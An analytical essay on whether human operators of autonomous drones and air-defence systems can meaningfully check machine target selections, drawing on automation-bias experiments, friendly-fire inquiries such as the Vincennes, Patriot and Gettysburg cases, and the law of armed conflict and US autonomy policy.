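*Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. The October figure is about one hit every ten seconds, but many pilots share this work and the count leaves out attacks that missed, so it does not show how busy any one operator was. A better measure would be how many requests each operator received in their busiest minutes, and how many they had time to check.

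### Do operators question the machine?

The calculations above use an assumed value for d, the chance that an operator notices an error. Automation bias would lower d. An operator with this bias accepts the machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence.

Researchers have not measured how much field operators of autonomous weapons can decide in the time available. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications and found none that directly examined how field operators decide to deploy these weapons. Most were about governance, design and development. The available experiments used students, volunteers, cadets and doctors.

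Cummings and Guerlain studied a planned version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, that operators could redirect in flight. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then asked them to choose which missile to send to a new target. Each student decided once from a printed table of missiles and targets, and once from a table that also showed the computer's ranking. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account intelligence information that they had.

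The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. A wrong ranking did not slow them down, so there is no sign that its conflict with their other information made them think longer. Accuracy may have dropped partly because students with a wrong ranking had an extra fact to consider. Their task was also to choose a missile, not to judge whether a target was legitimate.

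Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find the missiles that could reach the target but not recommend which to use. A drone's display could similarly show that a friendly patrol is 40 metres from the vehicle without recommending an attack. The operator would still benefit from the machine's search, but would probably decide more slowly.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a decision about whom to attack. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether the symbol had meant enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

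When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3 percent of the time. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when the feedback came in a text box from a machine without a human form, people reversed 65.1 percent of the identifications it disagreed with.

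These numbers are alarming, but participants who changed their answers were not necessarily being unreasonable. They did not know that the advice was random, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who gave in had also been less confident in their first answers. The symbol was gone, so participants had no further evidence to check, whereas a drone operator may still have a map that contradicts the machine. Participants could also take as long as they liked, so the study does not show what happens under a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of real military targeting.

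*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used time limits closer to those of a drone attack. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly hidden wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own. Two of the researchers had first run this test in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. People in that sample were more likely to change their answer if told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The later study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

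When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier images, members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. These rates probably understate the advice's effect, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already wrong and so matched the AI's, leaving them nothing to switch. In practice rounds, the public identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77 percent. If both groups were as accurate in the test, the public gave up about 35 percent of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the cadets about 11 percent.

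The public's accuracy of 52 percent was barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want advice. The cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish that military training was the cause, because the cadets also volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weak evidence that they distrusted the software, because the figure seems to count people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI.

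Time pressure does not always make people follow a machine more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice in about 7 percent of cases. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some earlier studies found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less.

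Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's answers carefully. A trained drone operator may therefore resist wrong advice better than Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

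The patrol case still needs an experiment that gives trained operators a wrong or dangerous target selection, a realistic deadline and a map that reveals the problem. Each study above has some of these elements, but none provides a value of d that a designer could safely use for a weapon.

### When operators approve almost everything

An operator who approves everything may have stopped checking, which critics call rubber-stamping. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. It also proposes regular audits of how often people overrule or change the machine's recommendations.

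The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because a careful operator will also approve nearly everything if the machine is usually right. Suppose again that the software is wrong 2 percent of the time. An operator who catches every error approves 98 percent of its selections, one who catches half approves 99 percent, and one who never looks approves 100 percent. These rates are even harder to tell apart in small samples. There is about a 13 percent chance that 100 selections contain no errors, in which case even the operator who catches every error would approve them all.

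Comparing quiet and busy periods would be more informative. If approvals rise when the operator is busy but the software is no more accurate, the operator is probably checking less. Response times would also help, since someone who approves in one second can't have completed an eight-second check. The most direct method is to include known errors in training exercises and count how many the operator catches. This measures d, although people who expect a test may be more careful than on an ordinary night.

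Auditors would also need records of the attacks that operators refused. Averre reports that Ukrainian troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA for verification, and that units earn points for verified hits and can spend those points on equipment. The videos could help investigators examine attacks that went ahead, but they would not show how often operators decided against one. The points also give crews an incentive to approve attacks.

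Outsiders often know too little to tell whether rubber-stamping has occurred. The Cipher Brief states that observers have already seen it in Gaza. Much of that debate concerns Lavender, Israeli software that searched data for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They instead attribute Lavender's use to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, slower reviews alone would not have solved the problem, because operators would still have applied the same standard.

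### When waiting for approval costs lives

Waiting for approval can also cause deaths if the weapon fails to fire, so The Cipher Brief supports letting interceptors act without approval in a mass drone attack. The earlier figures show how large the effect could be.

Suppose that defenders' software selects 100 targets, one every five seconds, and that 98 are Shaheds and two are mistakes. One operator can review 62 or 63. If each attack requires approval, about 37 Shaheds get through without anyone firing at them. If the operator can only veto attacks, the interceptors go after all 98. On the same assumptions about noticing and stopping errors, the veto leads to about 1.6 attacks on wrong targets and approval to about 0.6. Requiring approval therefore prevents roughly one wrong attack but lets about 37 Shaheds continue towards a city.

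Whether this is a good trade depends on what might be hit by mistake. If the defenders have cleared the airspace of crewed aircraft, it will probably be another drone, and few people would accept 37 bombs to save a drone. If a friendly helicopter is in the area, a mistake could kill its whole crew. Errors may also be rarer in the air. Lange argues that recognition software there has overtaken that of attack drones, partly because Russia builds only a few kinds of drone.

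The argument is much weaker for the vehicle on the road. If the vehicle escapes, there may be another chance to attack it, but a mistaken strike on the patrol beside it can't be undone. The software can also mistake more things for a target, and no one can clear a battlefield of people the way an air force can clear a block of airspace. Some vehicles are urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire at a town, but a commander would have to show that the threat was urgent.

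Even against Shaheds, these numbers depend on having only one operator. Two operators could review all 100 targets if the targets arrived at regular intervals. No Shahed would then escape for lack of approval, and requiring approval would lead to 1 wrong attack, compared with 1.3 under a veto. An army that is short of trained people, or faces a sudden surge of targets, may not have a second operator available.

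Defenders can also do part of the checking earlier. A Shahed at 185 km/h takes about six and a half minutes to cover 20 kilometres. If radar or other sensors detect it at that distance, someone can use that time to check the airspace for friendly aircraft, so that the pilot needs only a brief final look through the camera. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. The result of an early check can go out of date, so someone would have to warn the pilot if a helicopter took off in the meantime.

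## What do past accidents show about operators and their displays?

In the experiments described so far, a wrong decision to attack could not kill anyone. Official accident inquiries describe what operators did when they believed the danger was real. In four of the accidents below, the decision-makers relied on a tactical picture, and in the other two on drone video. None involved a lone operator attacking by forward camera, so each applies only partly to the patrol case.

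| Accident | What the machine contributed | Who decided to attack | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tracked the aircraft correctly but could not identify its type | The ship's captain, with an admiral's agreement | About four minutes, with less than one at the end |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Labelled it a missile heading for the battery | The Patriot crew, in self-defence | About one minute |
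| US F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently labelled it a ballistic missile | A command centre | Not published |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | Failed to mark the jet as friendly | The ship's captain | Not in the Navy's summary |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Carried the video, which people interpreted | The commander on the ground | More than four hours |
| Kabul, 2021 | Carried the video, which people interpreted | A strike commander | About eight hours |

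### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing some 290 people. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's recordings show that the airliner stayed in its air corridor and climbed throughout the flight. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards him.

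The mistake began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers an electronic challenge with a code. An operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which the equipment read codes had to be moved by hand, and the operator left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a military code once, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14. The airliner was sending a civilian code throughout. It had taken off 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the F-14 report.

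Rogers had the tactical picture on four large screens, each about a metre square. They could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not changes in its altitude. Altitude appeared on smaller readouts at individual consoles, which Rogers did not normally use because he thought his operators read them better. He kept his own display on the gunboats and followed the aircraft through spoken reports. In the last minute, a sailor repeatedly reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting. The sailor's own readout showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him, which also showed the aircraft climbing.

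Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, consulted Navy medical specialists about the false reports. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously fits new data to that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor had confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. The range was falling while the altitude rose, so this mistake would make a climb look like a dive. The recordings captured the data and the buttons people pressed, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

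Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had ignored warnings and could have attacked from either altitude. Fogarty's findings partly support Crist. He called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

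Fogarty nonetheless found no negligence by the crew and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crist gave the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, which the secretary of defense withdrew. Fogarty recommended that the display's designers consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe recommended that they separate crucial information from the rest, so that a captain would not have to keep switching between displays.

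### The Patriot shoot-downs

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot software identified such missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria were based on the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

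The crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no view of the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. British investigators thought that seeing the wider airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

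The crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten-second veto window described earlier. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, even if the crew had learned nothing new.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near the Iraqi city of Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre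 ordered the launch. The military punished nobody, and the published summary does not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by American batteries, so those two mistakes made up 18 percent of them. When real targets are this rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the software seldom mislabels a friendly aircraft.

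Crews had little reason to expect that. Hawley, an Army researcher, found that earlier tests had exposed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but the information never reached operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly to watch for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to follow aircraft had declined. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also list false targets on the Patriot display that simulators did not prepare crews for.

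The general who commissioned Hawley's work complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". That phrase describes automation bias, but it is harsh on the crew that fired on the Tornado, who had few ways to check the machine. Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much and traces the problem to what designers, trainers and commanders did years earlier.

An interceptor pilot with a forward camera may see a cockpit in time to break off, whereas a Patriot operator sees a symbol on a screen. A camera view would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more than rechecking their screen.

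### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s as they came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's team mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing at the ships.

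The team was working from an incomplete tactical picture. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. The crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who did not know about the IFF fault had come on shift while the jets were returning. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the attack so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

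An operator who thinks IFF is working will treat an aircraft's failure to reply as evidence that it may be hostile, even though a missing reply means very little when IFF is broken. The operators therefore needed to know the state of their equipment as much as the position of the jets.

The investigators found that faulty equipment did not excuse the attack. TWZ quotes them as saying the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, Justin Hodges. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping concerns to themselves and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group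 investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which here means challenging a doubtful decision. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The Navy removed Hodges from command the following month.

Air Force Times reports that the carrier group's military lawyer noticed that the display correctly showed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, for what others had identified as an enemy missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have come too late for the two jets already under attack, but the Gettysburg had also targeted a third.

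Both cruisers used the Aegis combat system. Its data contradicted what the crew of the Vincennes believed, while missing and faulty data helped to create the false belief on the Gettysburg. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the attack.

### Hours of video in Uruzgan and Kabul

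On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. Soldiers from a special operations unit nearby had taken the convoy for insurgents trying to outflank them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), a drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the special operations unit had been following the convoy for more than four hours.

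The video could show vehicles stopping and people getting out, but the people watching had to infer why. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports that at 6:15 a.m. the drone's pilot said 18 people had left the vehicles and were "spreading out". Both fighters preparing an attack and families taking a break from a long drive would do that. Some of the evidence was less ambiguous. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* notes that, according to the military's report, observers had seen two children before the strike.

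U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the official explanation of the attack on the convoy. The drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The ground commander, who had the authority to order the attack, did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. Command posts also failed to analyse the evidence. A good map could have shown the commander the vehicles' position and direction, although the misreading of the passengers began with the video.

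*U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported that the investigating general called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) spread the responsibility across ground units, air units and operations centres. The Air Force had an interest in doing so, but the punishments support its account. Four officers, including senior leaders of the battalion and brigade, received reprimands, and two junior officers received milder admonishments.

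An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after crews had followed a white car for about eight hours. The crews were expecting a bomb. The *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) notes that an attack three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss. The fact sheet recommends new procedures against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and discount the rest. It also recommends sharing situation awareness better during a strike and reviewing how staff check for civilians beforehand.

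An interceptor closing at 500 km/h from two kilometres reaches its target in about 14 seconds, and the delays assumed earlier leave the pilot about 12 seconds to decide. The people watching the Uruzgan convoy had four hours, more than a thousand times as long, so time pressure alone cannot explain why people misread video. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence against the current interpretation. People who already believe a convoy is hostile may just see more events to interpret as hostile the longer they watch.

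These crews still had urgent moments. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the gunship's commander warned at 5:31 that the aircraft could stay only about five more minutes unless it received a fire mission. Even a crew that has been watching for a long time has only two minutes to react if a child comes into view two minutes before a launch.

FPV drones fly much closer to the target, so their operators may see a child more clearly, though only near the end of the flight. These operators often decide alone. In Uruzgan, the commander who ordered the attack was in a different place from the people watching the video, and what the commander learned depended on what they chose to report.

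### Missing information or misread information?

Better sensors and data links are the remedy when operators make mistakes because they lack information. But if operators overlook or misread information they already have, a fuller display could make things worse by giving them more to look at.

The Tornado is the clearest case of missing information. The Vincennes is the clearest case of information being available, because two consoles in the same room showed the correct altitude. Even so, the captain did not have it, since his own screen couldn't show altitude and the voice report he received was wrong. Knowledge was also unevenly shared in Uruzgan, where observers had seen children but a commander did not understand who was in the vehicles. In Kabul, the child on the video suggests that evidence was overlooked, while the recommendation about sharing awareness suggests that some people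 lacked what others knew. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was unreliable, but investigators thought the captain had enough other information to hold fire. Too little is public about the F/A-18 near Karbala to say more than that several stations accepted a false classification.

The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, noted Flight 655 at 11,000 feet, correctly decided it was no threat and turned his attention to something else. His reasons included the absence of fighter radar signals and the aircraft's route, which would not bring it close to his ship. This suggests that the available data could support the right decision. Comparing the two captains isn't fair, however, because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes, whose crew were also in a gun battle.

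Both kinds of failure are possible in the patrol case. If the soldiers' radio breaks, the map shows an empty ditch, and the operator is in the same position as the Tornado's attackers. If the radio works but the operator keeps watching the video, the situation resembles the one aboard the Vincennes. Drawing the patrol's symbol on the video would help only in the second situation. In the first, it would help to warn the operator that the patrol's radio has gone silent, just as the Gettysburg's operators needed a warning about their IFF.

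A complete tactical picture also has to reach someone who can act on it. The lawyer on the carrier's side recognized the friendly tracks, but no immediate cease-fire followed. A drone crew's navigator could similarly recognize a mistake but fail to get through to a pilot who is concentrating on the target.

Agreement between sources can make operators more confident in an error. Suppose each Patriot battery's software mistakes an aircraft on a certain path for a missile once in 100 times. If the errors were independent, two batteries would both be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and a second report would be strong confirmation. But if both run the same software and the same feature of the flight path causes the error, the second battery will usually repeat it. Both are then wrong nearly once in 100 times, and the second report adds almost no evidence. The operators near Karbala became more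 confident as the reports accumulated, which was reasonable only if the reports were independent.

People can confirm one another's mistakes without any software. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger leader, describes a decision made in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. The snipers and machine-gunners had probably seen real movement, but they couldn't tell from it who was moving, and the intercepts had given everyone a reason to assume it was the enemy.

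Ramos concludes that a human should keep the decision to kill, because a machine calculates probabilities without understanding what it sees. He accepts that software flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His mistake is better evidence for such a warning than for the superiority of human judgement, since the judgement that failed was human. His account is also one person's memory of an event 17 years earlier, with no inquiry to compare it with.

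He allows that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. But the Vincennes, the Patriots and the Gettysburg all hit aircraft in the sky, where there was little visual clutter. The difficulty was that friendly or civilian aircraft shared the airspace with real threats, which can happen even when the background is empty.

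### The attacks that nobody investigates

Accident reports can show how a display contributed to a mistake, but not how often the same display prevented one. An inquiry usually begins because someone was killed or nearly killed. When an operator notices a patrol on the map and holds fire, there is often no inquiry and perhaps no record.

Studying only accidents can make a harmless habit look dangerous. Suppose operators carry out 1,000 attacks and check the map before 200 of them. If one attack in 200 goes wrong whether or not the operator checks, there will be one accident after a check and four without. Someone who studied only those five accidents would find that the operator had skipped the map in 80 percent of them, even though skipping it made no difference. A useful safeguard can also look worthless, because only its failures get a report. The Patriot war is unusual because a count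 of friendly sorties was published, but even that count doesn't show how many false alarms crews recognized and ignored.

Operators' memories are less reliable than recordings. Several people on the Vincennes remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, when the ship's data showed it at nearly 13,000 feet. Fogarty found that one supervisor's figure matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. A drone's recorded video would establish what the camera showed, but not whether the operator had looked at the map.

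An inquiry's findings may also depend on who conducts it. The armed forces involved conducted every official inquiry discussed here. The evidence on the 2026 deaths in Zaporizhzhia also comes largely from one side's investigators. Only the Tornado case has published findings from two countries. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. The British board agreed about the transponder but also listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and isolation as factors. A designer who read only the American summary might have fixed the transponder without changing the display.

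Some of the most useful evidence comes from shots that operators delayed or never took. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, which at the airliner's speed gave his crew about another minute and a half to find the mistake. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but never fired at it. Designers could learn as much from whatever stopped that attack as from the two missile launches.

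## Does approval based on a partial view satisfy law and policy?

The American strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, but the general who investigated it found no violation of the law of war. That law judges attackers on the information they had, or could reasonably have obtained, when they decided. An operator who approves an attack after seeing only part of the scene may therefore be acting lawfully if nobody could have checked the rest in time. The approval is much harder to defend legally if the operator had time to look at a map showing civilians beside the target and didn't.

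### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts that its forces must distinguish civilians from military targets and take feasible precautions.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, and choosing weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. Attackers must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

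These rules protect civilians, along with soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They don't protect soldiers from their own army's weapons. Killing the friendly patrol by mistake could breach orders or military discipline, but it would not normally violate the duty of distinction. Suppose instead that the people in the ditch are a family sheltering from shellfire, and that a reconnaissance crew has marked them on the map.

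| Duty | What someone has to know | With a family in the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | Whether the vehicle is a military target | The camera may be enough, if the vehicle is plainly a military one |
| Take precautions | Who is nearby, and what the attack is worth | Someone must check the map if there is time |
| Cancel | Whether the facts have changed, and whether a stop order still works | The operator must abort on learning of a danger that makes the attack unlawful, if the drone can still receive the order |

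The family's presence does not automatically make the attack unlawful. A commander might accept some risk to them if the vehicle were a launcher about to fire at a town, but would hardly do so for an empty lorry. The operator can't make that comparison from the video or the map, because neither shows how much the target matters.

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. With the slow drone described earlier, an eight-second check of the map still left the operator 23 seconds, so the check was clearly feasible. At 500 km/h from one kilometre away, there was no time for it. But the duty also applies to whoever planned the attack. If a commander expects civilians in the area and the weapon would leave no time to look for them, the commander should arrange an earlier check or choose another weapon.

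When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it stated that attackers have to base their decisions on information from all sources "reasonably available" to them. A map on the next screen would seem to qualify. But the duty is to make an effort, so an operator who looked at the map and honestly misread it may have complied. One who never looked would need a good reason, such as a more urgent danger on the video.

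Britain also understood the duty to cancel an attack as applying only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. An operator whose link has failed can no longer cancel, so the duty no longer protects the family. Whoever launches such a drone therefore needs to consider beforehand that the link may fail.

### What a commander can settle beforehand

The protocol does not require one person to know everything. A commander can decide in advance that a certain kind of vehicle is a military target, how much military value it has, which areas are off limits and what the drone should do if the link fails. A pilot and a navigator may together meet duties that the pilot could not meet alone.

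Some of the commander's information goes out of date faster than the rest. A tank will still be a tank hours later, but an empty road may be full of people in five minutes. The operator therefore needs to know what has changed since the commander decided.

Suppose the order permits an attack only if no known civilian is within 100 metres, the map is less than five seconds old and the abort command works. These limits are useful only if the display shows whether each one is met. If it doesn't show the map's age, for example, the operator can't tell whether the order permits the attack.

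It is less clear how many engagements one such decision can cover. The protocol does not define the size of an "attack". A commander who sends ten drones into an area might be launching one attack, with one set of precautions, or ten attacks that each need their own. The reported test near Bakhmut raises this problem because the drones selected targets within an area a person had chosen. The larger the area and the longer the search, the harder it is to argue that a single decision at launch covered every target.

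### The American standard of human judgement

The Department of Defense's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the person's decision, which may come before launch. It does not require an operator to control the weapon by hand.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping this wording from its 2012 directive and missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) counts the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the short directive. Some flexibility is sensible, because an officer defending a ship from missiles can't deliberate for as long as one planning a strike on a parked lorry. But under this standard, the drone operator can't tell whether watching the video alone is enough.

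The directive is clearer about what counts as a failure. As quoted by Deveraux, it defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". This covers the friendly patrol as well as the family, so American policy addresses a danger to friendly forces that the protocol leaves largely to military discipline. The directive also has a clause on the operator's interface.

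The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This includes existing weapons that engineers have modified to become autonomous. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the first approval no longer covers them.

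The drone in the patrol example would probably not need this senior review. Its operator selects the vehicle, which makes it semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. If the manufacturer added a mode in which the drone searched for vehicles by itself, the review would apply. The requirement depends on who selects the target, so it doesn't matter that the forward camera hides the patrol. The drone would still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

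The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. The 2023 version extended this to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The exemption covers only weapons used against equipment, such as incoming missiles. This makes sense when seconds matter and a missile has nobody aboard, but limiting a weapon to equipment doesn't protect people inside an aircraft that the software has mislabelled. The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado had misclassified it as a missile.

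Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the senior reviews are. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official as saying that the department had begun applying the new process but that the details were classified. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

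### The directive and Congress in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been announced by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known.

The order tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews in the new version. But it also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A drone that continues its attack after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with that definition, unless the Pentagon counts limits set before launch as control.

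CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. A new definition could subject more drones to senior review or exempt some from it. It would not by itself help an operator who personally selects the target but can't see the patrol.

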